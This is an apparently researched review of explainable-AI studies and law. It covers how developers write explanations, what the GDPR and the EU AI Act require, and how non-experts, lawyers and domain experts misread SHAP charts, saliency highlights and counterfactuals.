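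In the first experiment, the researchers randomly gave 124 participants one of six versions of a policy. The short versions contained one sentence from the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which calls for plain-language documentation and clear, timely and accessible explanations. The long versions added specific requirements, such as describing the system's limitations, saying how to report harm, and writing at an eighth-grade reading level (for readers of about 13). Short and long versions either gave no purpose for the policy or said it was meant to support effective collaboration between humans and AI or people's dignity. Participants chose which readers to write for and assessed their own compliance with the policy.

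The second experiment ran in the next semester with 70 participants. It used only the long policy, and compliance counted towards the grade. This time the researchers also specified the readers. The global explanation was a handbook for nurses and volunteers, and the individual explanation was a handout for patients.

The researchers scored compliance with nine requirements. In a separate analysis, they looked for four ways an explanation could fail its readers, using only the explanations from the first experiment that addressed nurses or patients. Two raters checked their coding on 40 explanations and agreed almost perfectly.

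| Problem | How common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unintelligible even to experts, or technically wrong | 7% of individual and 12% of global explanations | The SHAP values for the top row of pixels, printed as a list of numbers |
| Requires machine learning expertise | 88% of all solutions | "Confusion matrix" and "train/test data" left unexplained |
| Requires medical expertise | 22% of individual explanations for patients | "Neovascularization" left unexplained |
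| Ignores how people will use the system | 66% of participants | No word to patients on what the result means for them |

Many of the explanations read like internal documentation for other machine learning specialists. In the first experiment, almost every individual explanation marked parts of the eye image, often with no guidance on how to interpret the marks. One participant did much better, telling the patient in plain words that the scan showed a serious condition, what it could do to their sight, and that they should see a specialist urgently. The clinicians the researchers consulted wanted patients to get even less technical information than the best solutions gave.

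The policy's length and purpose made hardly any difference. Grading raised compliance with most requirements, but even with grading, only 20% of participants reported which personal data the system used, and 47% said how to report misuse or harm. In the first experiment, 87.7% of individual explanations required machine learning expertise, compared with 85.7% in the second. The one clear improvement was that more participants considered how people would use the system, for example by including next steps for patients.

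The 88% figure is the researchers' own judgement, as no nurse or patient read the explanations. They had interviewed regulators, medical professionals and patients, and had spent two years attending diabetes conferences, but they acknowledge that their background may have made them harsher than average users. Agreement between raters doesn't show that they were right, because raters who share a mistaken view of what nurses understand would still agree. However, recognising faults such as a missing caption or a printed list of pixel values doesn't depend much on the rater's taste.

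The reading-level results deserve less weight. Only four individual explanations passed the eighth-grade test, and no participant passed it on both pages. But the test uses a standard formula that counts syllables per word and words per sentence. A text that is clear to a nurse can fail it by using terms like "diabetic retinopathy", which has nine syllables in two words.

The effect of grading is also hard to isolate because the second experiment changed the participants and named the readers as well as enforcing the policy. A course that mostly taught LIME and similar tools may also have encouraged participants to use them. However, these differences don't explain why participants who knew they were writing for patients still described surrogate models and feature importance. In their written reflections, participants complained about the reading level but rarely considered what a patient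 would want to know. One argued that "perfect English and documentation skills aren't typically required of software experts".

This fits Miller and colleagues' account better than one based on cost or publication, since the participants had eight hours for the task and no paper to publish. Cost did affect who took part, though. The researchers say that an experiment this large, with roughly 1,550 hours of participants' work, would not have been feasible with professional developers.

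### What the law requires, and for whom

European law already requires some explanations to be intelligible. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 12(1) requires this information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that means. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", but the score it disclosed suggested her credit was very good.

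A Viennese court appointed an expert to list what the company should disclose. The list included the mathematical formula, the customer's value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value, which another expert could have used to check the score. But the Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used, however complex the system is. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

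This right is meant to let people contest decisions about themselves, so it does not extend to the loan officer. It also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. However, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

The EU AI Act covers the officer's side. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in credit assessment and medicine.

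| Provision | Who should understand | What they should be able to do or know |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Decision subjects | Understand the procedure and principles behind an automated decision, and contest it |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers (organisations that use the system) | Interpret its output and use it appropriately, with clear and comprehensible instructions |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People who oversee the system | Understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, guard against overreliance and overrule it |
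| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision subjects | Know the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |

Article 14 comes closest to what a loan officer needs, but neither it nor Article 13 prescribes a test of comprehension. Both will apply later than planned. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to start. According to the National Law Review, it moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

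Whether the delay covers Article 86 is less clear. Another law firm, White & Case, says in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the delay covers most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, which contains Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests it kept its original date of 2 August 2026, but it depends on a category of system that Chapter III defines.

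It is uncertain whether such rules can make developers write better explanations. Nahar and colleagues' results are discouraging, since their participants also had a policy that demanded clear language. But the risk of losing a mark is a much weaker incentive than the risk of a fine or a court order, and developers in regulated fields such as medicine can normally consult compliance specialists. The Court also suggested a specific form of explanation, which the experimental policy didn't. The instruction "say what would have changed the result" is easier to follow than "be clear", but nobody has yet repeated the experiment with an instruction like that. For now, regulation seems to be a minor motive, at least among the mostly academic respondents to Srinivas and colleagues' survey, 9% of whom named compliance as a goal of their explanations.

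### When a technical reader is the right reader

Engineers need explanations too, so it is reasonable to write for them. Bhatt and colleagues describe a company that trained one model to detect smiles and another to detect raised cheeks. Highlighting showed that the second model was relying on the mouth, because smiles and raised cheeks tend to occur together. An engineer can act on that finding, and a chart that only engineers can read is good enough for that purpose. Miller and colleagues also say that not every XAI paper needs an experiment with people, and that computed proxies are valid, particularly for early work.

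Srinivas and colleagues do not criticize researchers who study a model's internal computations to learn how deep learning works, and whose results a loan officer need not understand. They mainly criticize methods that researchers present as useful to particular people. They argue that researchers develop these methods before deciding what an explanation is for, what properties it must have, how to test it, and what its reader can do with it. Only 11% of the 617 papers offered a formal definition of explainability.

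An explanation can be faithful to the model and still leave out what its user needs. A saliency map may correctly highlight a breast lesion that the radiologist has already found, but it doesn't show risk factors or what to do next. A counterfactual may accurately describe how the model would treat a younger applicant, but applicants can't change their age.

One objection to the position paper is that theory often follows practice. Deep learning, for example, advanced through trial and error, and much of its theory is still missing. Srinivas and colleagues reply that deep learning's progress could be measured by whether a model's predictions improved, whereas XAI has no comparable measure. This reply seems right for explanations meant to help people decide, but it is weaker for debugging, where an engineer can fix the fault and see whether the model improves. Most survey respondents did find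 XAI helpful (44% significantly and 32% moderately). However, the researchers warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to answer, and that earlier work found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

The exemption is harder to apply once a method is used outside the laboratory. SHAP charts can be good for debugging, but a supplier can also show them to loan officers without running a new study. Srinivas and colleagues propose that researchers first test whether a computed score predicts how well human decision makers perform a specific task. If it does, developers could use the score to compare versions of an explanation for that task without recruiting loan officers for every change.

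## What do non-experts misread in standard explanations?

A loan officer who sees "income +17.5, payment record +12.5" beside a refused application might draw at least five conclusions.

| Conclusion | Do the two shares support it? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Income counted most in this score | Yes, by SHAP's way of dividing the points | The shares |
| Income raised this score | Yes, compared with the average applicant | The shares and the baseline |
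| Earning more would raise it further | No | An ICE curve or a counterfactual |
| Income matters most for everyone | No | A global explanation |
| Income causes repayment | No | A study of borrowers |

Even the second conclusion can mislead an officer who forgets the baseline. The officer may think that income counted in favour of approval and look elsewhere for the reason for the refusal, although another £4,000 a year would have got the applicant the loan.

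The last three are *out-of-scope inferences*, conclusions drawn from an explanation that does not contain the information needed for them. They can still be true. The applicant's ICE curve shows that her score would rise if she earned more. But an officer who inferred this from the shares would be right only by luck, because the shares describe the income she has now, and a model that stopped rewarding income above £38,000 could produce the same two numbers.

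The fourth conclusion applies one applicant's explanation to all applicants. The fifth infers what makes people repay from how the model works. High earners in the bank's old files may have repaid more often because they had steadier jobs, in which case a pay rise alone would not make anyone more likely to repay.

### From single cases to the whole model

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people lower their estimate of how well they understand a device or natural phenomenon after they have to explain it. They called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It is stronger for systems with complicated causes, such as crossbows or tides, than for facts, procedures or film plots. One reason seems to be that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the parts work together.

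Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, suspected that SHAP encourages the same mistake, because it shows a clear effect for each of a model's inputs but not how they interact. Their participants played private lenders on a fictional website, where each loan request came with a predicted risk that the borrower would miss a payment. A random forest made each prediction from seven inputs by combining the votes of 100 decision trees.

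The explanation looked like a spreadsheet with 16 loan requests, one per row. A red cell meant that its value raised the predicted risk, a blue cell meant that its value lowered the risk, and a stronger colour meant a larger effect. Participants could load other requests, invent their own, and hover over a cell to see the size of its effect. For one borrower, having three or more dependants took 7 percentage points off the baseline of 32%, the share of requests in the data that had ended in default.

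Forty people recruited through a university mailing list took part by video call with a moderator. A further 107 people, all crowd workers required to have a degree, did the study alone. At each stage, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they understood which inputs mattered more than others, and a 7 meant they also understood how inputs interact.

| Stage | Moderated group (40) | Crowd workers (107) |
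|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | (stage omitted) | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked participants to place a borrower's predicted risk in one of five ranges, and two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the crowd workers 2.66, a little better than the 1.86 expected from guessing. Nobody took the test without having seen the SHAP table, so the experiment can't show how much the table taught them.

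The crowd workers' final ratings of their own understanding were lower than their ratings before they saw any explanation. But this drop is weak evidence of an illusion specific to SHAP, since most people would lower their ratings after learning that they got three answers out of eight. Crowd workers were also fairly confident before they saw the table, which added only 0.42 points. The earlier drop in the moderated group is stronger evidence, because these participants lowered their ratings after trying to write an explanation, before anyone told them they were wrong.

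The six moderated participants who thought aloud while they worked all noticed that inputs interact, but they often over- or underestimated how much. Some generalized from a few striking cases, concluding for example that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and overlooked another input that had contributed. Others expected each input to push the risk steadily in one direction, and judged the model illogical when an input did not.

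A loan officer doesn't normally have to predict a model's output for new applicants, and Chromik and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to do this correctly for complex models. She may still try, and if she believes she has worked out the model's rules after reading fifty charts, she may stop checking whether the fifty-first case fits them.

### Noticing what is missing

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested out-of-scope inferences more directly. They gave 200 crowd workers in the United Kingdom explanations of a model that sorts people into high or low risk of a chronic disease, using measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Half saw explanations of a decision tree, and half saw explanations of a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. Both models are simple enough for the explanations to be completely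 faithful, so unfaithful explanations could not have caused the participants' mistakes.

Each participant saw four kinds of explanation, each for a different disease and person:

- A *feature importance chart* showed how much the model relied on each input overall. Unlike SHAP's shares for one applicant, it was global and had no plus or minus signs.
- A *decision surface* was a coloured map of how one person's result would change if two inputs varied and the rest stayed fixed, much like an ICE curve with two inputs.
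- A *counterfactual* stated in words which new values of two inputs would have changed the result.
- The *model architecture* was the model itself, as a tree diagram or as an equation with a table of its weights.

Participants then judged two statements about each explanation as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement. The other was outside its scope, so the correct answer was "cannot infer".

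| Explanation | Correct about the information given | Example of an out-of-scope statement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | BMI and glucose, the two inputs on the map, influenced this result most |
| Feature importance chart | 68% | A higher BMI and age would raise the predicted risk |
| Counterfactual | 53% | BMI and glucose, the two inputs it mentions, influenced this result most |
| Model architecture | 50% | Blood pressure influenced this result most |

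Participants were much worse at noticing that information was missing. They did best with the counterfactual explanation, where 39% correctly answered "cannot infer", compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three possible answers. They did significantly worse with each of the other three explanations.

The researchers' software picked the two inputs on the decision surface at random from those the model used, but many participants took them to be the most important inputs. Xuan and colleagues suggest confirmation bias as the reason: readers see an input change the result and assume it must be the one that matters most. A person who concluded from the importance chart that a higher BMI would raise the risk also made an unsupported inference, similar to the loan officer's third conclusion, because the chart did not show whether an input raised or lowered the risk.

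Participants found the decision surface and the importance chart easier to understand than the other two explanations, and they also understood the content of these two best. But they noticed missing information less often in them than in the counterfactual. Xuan and colleagues conclude that people are most likely to misread easy explanations. Readers who get a good answer to their first question from a clear picture may not think about what it leaves out.

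Participants understood the model architecture explanation least and rated it the hardest, but the main analysis found no significant difference between it and the two easy explanations in how often people noticed missing information. The finding that easy explanations lead people to read too much into them therefore depends heavily on the counterfactual explanation.

Choosing "cannot infer" does not necessarily show understanding either, since a participant who could not understand a counterfactual might also have picked it and scored a point. Xuan and colleagues checked whether less confident people chose it more often and found hardly any difference. Reluctance to choose it may matter more. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it fewer than two times on average, perhaps because people expect test questions to have answers. This reluctance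 could inflate the number of out-of-scope inferences for all four explanations.

People who read too much into the importance chart or the model architecture were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer". For the other two explanations, the difference was not significant. Participants who did well on questions about the information given were no better than the rest at noticing what was missing, so a bank that tests whether its officers can read a chart correctly would not learn whether they read too much into it.

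### Misreading the highlight itself

People can misread an explanation even when they only have to report what it shows. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 50 crowd workers. Each saw 150 sentences from online reviews that an AI had supposedly sorted into positive and negative. Words were shaded red, with a deeper red for words that had influenced the AI more. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the AI, from 1 to 7. The researchers had assigned the shades at random, so participants could judge a word's importance only by its colour.

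The depth of the colour affected the ratings far more than anything else did, so people had grasped the basic idea. But at the same shade, ratings also rose with word length, probably because longer words have a larger coloured area, then fell again beyond about eight letters. People also gave lower ratings in longer sentences, and their ratings for the same shade gradually rose over the 150 sentences.

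The question was about the model, but participants' own opinions also influenced their ratings. They gave higher ratings to words with a strongly positive or negative meaning, as if they were partly rating which words they would have relied on themselves. One participant saw a red full stop after "Room was amazing." in a hotel review and rated it only 3, unsure why a full stop would be important.

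Schuff and colleagues repeated the study twice, first with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 people who saw highlights from integrated gradients, a widely used attribution method, instead of random ones. Word length was the only irrelevant factor that distorted ratings in all three studies. Sentence length and sentence order each distorted them in two, and emotional words only in the first. A follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), found that the words next to a highlighted word also distort ratings.

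The third study also tested two corrections. One replaced the shading with bars of equal width, set apart from the text. This removed the effect of word length. The other used the first study's results to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and lightened or darkened their shading to compensate. This stopped the ratings from drifting as the session went on, but it replaced the original word-length distortion with a different one that was just as large.

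Most other distortions remained under both corrections. For example, people still judged a word's importance partly by how its colour ranked against the colours of the other words in the sentence. Using bars did not prevent this, although the researchers had expected it to because people can compare a bar with its fixed top and bottom.

### Does the problem lie with the reader or the explanation?

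There are two main accounts of these mistakes, and they lead to different remedies.

The first concerns the reader. People overestimate how well they understand complicated things, and they apply everyday ideas about reasons to a model. If a colleague says she refused a loan because of the applicant's income, a listener can reasonably assume that a higher income would have changed her mind, that she would treat other applicants the same way, and that she thinks income affects repayment. The last three of the loan officer's conclusions are these same assumptions applied to a SHAP chart. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that people generally make sense of AI explanations through the concepts they use to understand behaviour.

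The second account looks to the explanation. A chart that shows "+17.5" without its baseline can't be read correctly by someone who does not already know the baseline. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024), a healthcare study, gives an idea of how many meanings such a number could have. Participants saw a percentage for each feature of a patient whose cancer risk a model had predicted, and chose the best description of it from four:

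- how much the predicted risk would change if the feature went back to its baseline value
- how important the feature's value is relative to the baseline, over different combinations of the other features
- the portion of the predicted risk that belongs to the feature
- the average predicted risk for patients with that value

Only the second reading describes SHAP, but all four are plausible when a percentage appears without explanation. Technical readers can have similar trouble. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites research in which practitioners' expectations of local feature importance did not consistently match the methods' assumptions.

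If the first account is right, a fuller chart will not help much. Readers have to find out that they are wrong, for example by predicting an output or explaining the model and then seeing the correct answer. This made people less confident in Chromik and colleagues' study, although the writing task had a significant effect only in the moderated group. The researchers did not test participants again, so it is unknown whether seeing their mistakes also improved their understanding.

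If the second account is right, designers can prevent mistakes without training anyone, by stating the baseline, adding the missing information or changing the display. The best evidence comes from Schuff and colleagues' study, where bar charts removed a distortion without any instruction to the readers. Xuan and colleagues suggest pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps, such as a counterfactual with an importance chart, so that readers no longer have to guess which inputs matter most, but they have not tested this. They doubt that a list of limitations would work as well, because no list could cover everything a chart leaves out.

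Their own experiment gives some reason for that doubt. A note beside the importance chart explained that the chart showed how important each input was "overall", and participants could reread the note while they answered. Most still drew conclusions about the direction of an input's effect. A short note on scope is evidently not enough to prevent this misreading, at least when it explains what the chart shows but not what it leaves out.

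Neither account explains every misreading. A missing baseline is a fault in the explanation that readers can't correct by being more modest. But a reader who discounts a full stop highlighted in bright red has all the information she needs and overrides it. Jacovi and colleagues combine the two accounts by asking which everyday concepts people will look for in an explanation and which of these a given method fails to supply. They argue that adding the missing concepts should make misunderstanding less likely.

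Researchers have largely not tested whether non-experts draw the fifth conclusion, that income causes repayment. Neither Chromik's team nor Xuan's asked participants what they had concluded about causes in the world. Reading a model's explanations as causal may be the most consequential mistake for a manager who uses them to set policy.

### Would professionals make the same mistakes?

The participants in these experiments had much in common with non-expert decision makers. All of Chromik and colleagues' crowd workers were supposed to have a degree, and 64% of Xuan and colleagues' participants had at least a bachelor's. Few knew much about AI. In Xuan and colleagues' study, 79% reported no or negligible knowledge of machine learning algorithms. But the participants lacked domain expertise and were not responsible for the outcome. Chromik and colleagues warn that physicians and risk managers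 may reason very differently.

Professionals would probably still make some of these mistakes. A loan officer can understand lending without knowing that SHAP measured from a baseline of 40, and a long coloured word can look as misleadingly important to a lawyer as to a crowd worker because it fills the same space on the screen. Professionals could be even more likely to substitute their own opinions, because they have firmer views on what ought to matter.

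Taking more care may not, by itself, improve professionals' understanding much. On average, Chromik and colleagues' moderated participants explored the SHAP table for 9.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 for the crowd workers, but got only 0.19 more questions right out of eight, though their wrong answers were somewhat closer to the right ones. The groups also differed in other ways (half of the moderated group had no degree yet), so this is only a rough guide to how much extra time would help a loan officer.

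There is little direct evidence from experts. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts about explanations of automated decisions under the GDPR. One called a SHAP plot "too difficult for me", and another said they usually understand text better than plots. Two thought the explanations could mislead people, while another said they made the model understandable. Because these are opinions rather than test results, they show that some experts struggle with SHAP plots, but not which of the five conclusions those experts would draw.

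## Do education, subject knowledge or AI training prevent these mistakes?

A university education does little to prevent these mistakes. The crowd workers in Chromik and colleagues' lending experiment had to have degrees, yet they averaged fewer than three correct answers out of eight. All 200 people who read Baer's highlighted line charts also had degrees, and many scored close to chance.

More specific knowledge helps prevent some mistakes. People who know a subject are better at noticing when a model is wrong about it, and people who know machine learning seem more willing to ask what an explanation leaves out. But neither kind of knowledge guarantees that someone can read a SHAP chart, and some AI training may make people trust numbers they can't interpret.

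### AI students and unlabelled numbers

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 undergraduates on an AI course with 83 crowd workers who had never taken one and reported no knowledge of programming or AI. The students had already sat exams on reinforcement learning, the method used to train the program that gave the explanations. The two groups were similar in age and education, and nobody was over 25.

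Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots, each succeeding once and failing once. All three made exactly the same moves, and differed only in the text that accompanied them:

- One robot gave reasons for its moves in everyday language.
- One only stated the move, such as "I will move right".
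- One displayed a row of numbers without labels.

The numbers were *Q-values*, the program's estimates of how much future reward each move would bring. In a situation $s$, the program chooses the move $a$ with the highest value, $\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$. If the values for left, right and forward were 2.1, 3.4 and 0.8, the robot would go right. Someone reading the numbers could not tell whether it did so because of a boulder, the lava or a shorter route.

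Participants ranked the robots on five questions, without ties, and explained each ranking in writing. Overall, both groups preferred the robot that gave reasons. It also made jokes, so its personality may partly explain this preference. The groups disagreed about the other two robots.

| Question | AI students preferred | People without AI knowledge preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Which is easier to understand? | The plain statement | The plain statement |
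| Which is more intelligent? | The numbers | Neither |
| Which inspires more confidence? | Neither | The plain statement |
| Which deserves a second chance? | Neither | The plain statement |
| Which is friendlier? | The plain statement | The plain statement |

The AI students rated the robot with the numbers as more intelligent, although they found it harder to understand. Many wrote that the numbers showed an algorithm at work and could help them find faults if the robot failed. One said they did not understand the method but "could see that it was using some mathematical calculations". Only a small minority worked out that the highest number determined the move.

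Some people without AI knowledge were also impressed by the numbers. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." Others associated numbers with precision and words with subjectivity. The group without AI knowledge still preferred the plain statement on every question except intelligence, mostly because it confirmed that the robot was doing what it said.

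Ehsan and colleagues call this faith in numbers unwarranted, which seems a little harsh on the students. The numbers did determine the moves, and the plain statement gave no information about how the robot chose them. Participants also had to rank the robots' intelligence by their explanations, even if they thought all three were equally intelligent. But the students were mostly wrong to believe they could use the numbers to repair the robot, since Q-values do not show why the program came to prefer one move to another.

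The rankings measure impressions, and a space game with unlabelled numbers differs greatly from a credit decision. But the experiment gives a bank a reason not to rely on its data scientists to judge whether a chart is clear enough for loan officers. The officers may trust "+17.5" because they don't understand it, and the data scientists because they recognise a calculation. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that a similar attitude may explain earlier findings that data scientists over-trust SHAP.

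An AI background can also make people read numbers more carefully. Ehsan and colleagues cite an ethnographic study in which business analysts treated a model's accuracy score as an overall grade, while data scientists considered which kinds of error the model made. This matters in lending, because a model that is right 80% of the time might make most of its errors by refusing people who would have repaid, or by approving people who won't.

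### More experience, more criticism

People with more AI experience may also be harder to satisfy. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested explanations in DashAI, free software for training models without programming. Ten machine learning novices and ten experts each spent about an hour with the software. They had to produce and interpret a SHAP explanation, a partial dependence plot and a chart of *permutation importance*, which shows how much worse a model performs after the software shuffles the values of one input.

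The novices rated the explanations more highly, especially for usefulness, accuracy and trust. The experts were more critical of how complete and detailed the explanations were. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.082). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in twelve. The researchers also reduced each person's average rating to "above" or "below" the median before comparing the groups, which discarded information, a serious loss in a study of only 20 people.

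If the difference is real, the experts may have noticed gaps that the novices missed, or they may have wanted more detail for their own work. A test with right and wrong answers could distinguish between these possibilities, but Abarca and colleagues report success rates only for both groups together. All 20 participants completed the permutation importance task, 18 the partial dependence task and 16 the SHAP task. The four who failed the SHAP task could have been novices, experts or a mixture.

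These results don't contradict the robot experiment. Someone can value numbers as raw material and still complain about having too few of them. The students in that experiment were also still learning the subject. Trust in unexplained numbers may fade with experience, but neither study followed people long enough to test this.

### Lawyers reading a credit refusal

Data protection lawyers are highly educated, used to difficult documents, and professionally interested in whether an explanation is good enough. For *The explanation dialogues*, researchers contacted about thirty experts on AI and the GDPR. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

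The experts acted as a bank's internal legal consultant. The bank's model, a random forest trained on German credit data, was right about 81.5% of the time, and the bank refused applicants whose predicted risk was too high. Each expert considered two refusals, one correct and one mistaken. They all saw a global SHAP plot and two of three local explanations: a SHAP plot for the applicant, a table of counterfactuals from a method called DiCE, and two written rules from a method called LORE, one giving the reason for the refusal and the other describing what would have led to approval.

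| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Main reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP plot | 9 | Little help with the decision, and nothing about the applicant |
| Local SHAP plot | 8 | Opinions divided on clarity, but poor for checking lawfulness and fairness |
| DiCE counterfactuals | 6 | Helpful details, but disagreement over how easy they were to understand |
| LORE rules | 4 | Anything from "hardly helpful" to "fairly intelligible" |

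Legal training did not make the plots easy to read. One interviewee said the explanations were hard to understand "even [for] me, who has read a paper or two". Another expert wrote that they would need more training to interpret the global plot.

But the experts did notice what the explanations left out. They saw that the global plot contained nothing about the individual applicant, and asked which data the bank had used to train the model. One tried to argue that the applicant was creditworthy and concluded that the plot alone could not support a coherent argument. Most crowd workers in Xuan and colleagues' experiment failed to notice such gaps. The lawyers probably did better because they knew what they needed the explanation for. Someone who has to contest a refusal soon notices that a ranking of inputs across all applicants doesn't explain why this applicant was refused.

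The comparison favors the lawyers, though, because the questionnaire asked them directly whether each explanation contained enough information, whereas the crowd workers had to notice for themselves that a particular statement claimed too much. These lawyers had also worked on AI before, so most lawyers would probably find the plots harder.

One expert's comment suggests that experts could overinterpret explanations too. The expert suspected that the global importance plot was misleading because moving money from a savings account to a current account would not improve an applicant's chances. Such a plot doesn't imply that it would. The expert may have taken the plot as advice, or may have worried that customers would. In either case, knowing how banking works made the expert doubt the inference.

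The experts gave much the same answers about the mistaken refusal as about the correct one. They may still have recognised the mistake. Some said they would need the same information in either case, which is a reasonable view for someone who checks whether a bank has met its legal duties. The study therefore can't show whether an explanation would help a lawyer find a wrong decision.

### Mushroom experts and students

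The lawyers were experts in regulation rather than lending. In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 mushroom experts and 26 students about a model that sorts mushrooms into edible and inedible or poisonous. The mushroom experts knew the model's subject. Some of the students came from computing and knew data analysis well, while others came from the social sciences and humanities.

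All participants went through the same slides and said what they were thinking. The slides contained ordinary statistical charts, LIME and SHAP explanations, counterfactuals, and *anchors*, which are short rules for when the model will almost always give the same answer. For each slide, the researchers asked participants what they had learned from it about distinguishing edible mushrooms from the rest.

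All 13 experts avoided the mistake that question invites, which is to infer facts about mushrooms from the behaviour of a model. This is much like concluding from a SHAP chart that higher income makes people repay. The experts said that whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its species, so one has to identify the species first. Many also guessed at how the model identified species and suggested adding information to the data, such as the mushrooms' habitat. They used the explanations mainly to check whether the data matched nature.

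However, their knowledge did not help them understand the model. When a slide conflicted with what they knew, they tended to stop examining it, and some talked about mushroom biology instead. According to Bobek and colleagues, some did this because they could not read the chart, and others because they thought its contents were useless for identifying a species. Few asked how the model reached its answers.

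The experts may have been right about mushrooms and still have missed something about the model. It classified 99.97% of cases correctly, but that accuracy applies to records like those in the data set, many of which a computer had generated from a smaller number of real observations. An expert who looked further might have learned how the model did so well on those records and whether its method would work in a forest.

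The students, by contrast, concentrated on the charts and rarely asked whether the data were sound. Some assumed that experts had helped to compile the data, and a few suspected that ChatGPT had invented them. Some who claimed to know a lot about mushrooms said they would follow the AI's judgement over their own. The interviewers were university teachers, which Bobek and colleagues acknowledge may have affected what students were willing to say.

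Skill with data seems to have affected how understandable people found the explanations more than what they took from them. The computing students rated the explanations fairly understandable, while the other students rated them fairly incomprehensible. But students' skill in reading charts made no significant difference to how they interpreted the explanations. The experts also rated the explanations fairly understandable, although their most common emotional reaction was feeling overwhelmed, and some avoided interpreting the slides at all. Most people in every group said these were the hardest data visualisations they had ever seen.

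These findings come from the researchers' analysis of what people said aloud, not from a test with right and wrong answers. The two main groups also differed in ways other than their knowledge of mushrooms. For example, teachers interviewed the students in person, while the experts spoke to the researchers by video call.

### Familiar and unfamiliar digits

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, gave the same people one subject they knew and one they didn't, which avoided comparing different kinds of people. All 96 participants, native English speakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland, judged a neural network's readings of handwritten digits, both ordinary ones and ones in Kannada, an Indian script.

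For each script, participants saw 21 images, 12 that the network had classified correctly and nine that it had classified incorrectly. Each image appeared beside three similar ones from the network's training data, which served to explain its answer. Participants had also seen a standard printed version of each digit. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the network was correct, and how helpful the examples were. Ford and Keane counted a rating of 4 or 5 as accepting the network's answer, and 1 or 2 as rejecting it.

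| Result | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that people accepted | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that people rejected | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of examples for correct answers | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of examples for wrong answers | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Seconds spent on correct answers | 11.5 | 13.3 |
| Seconds spent on wrong answers | 15.4 | 15.4 |

Subject knowledge mattered much more for catching errors than for accepting correct answers. People can confirm that two shapes look alike without knowing the script, but they have to know it to tell which small differences matter. For example, English readers know that a 2 may have a loop at the bottom and that a closed loop at the top makes it an 8, but they don't know the equivalent rules for Kannada.

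The examples may have made errors look more convincing, because they show images that the network treats as similar. Ford and Keane describe an earlier experiment, which used only familiar digits, in which people judged errors less harshly when they saw examples like these. Everyone in the newer experiment saw examples, so it can't show whether the examples helped or harmed people who didn't know the script. Participants did not seem to notice how much worse they were doing. They spent no extra time on the network's errors in Kannada, and their trust in the system was about the same for both scripts.

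Explanations that show similar past cases could have the same effect in lending. A trainee who sees that three earlier applicants with comparable incomes failed to repay might agree with a refusal. An experienced loan officer might notice that all three had seasonal jobs and the new applicant does not. But reading digits is a simpler skill than judging borrowers, and almost every adult has practised it since childhood. The network was also wrong unusually often (on 43% of the images), so the exact percentages would not carry over to a bank.

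Subject expertise seems to apply only to familiar material. Ford and Keane cite work by Searston and Tangen in which fingerprint experts were faster and more accurate than novices at comparing fingerprints, but no better with upside-down faces. A radiologist skilled at reading scans may therefore have no advantage in reading a SHAP chart about those scans. This would fit the difficulties the mushroom experts had.

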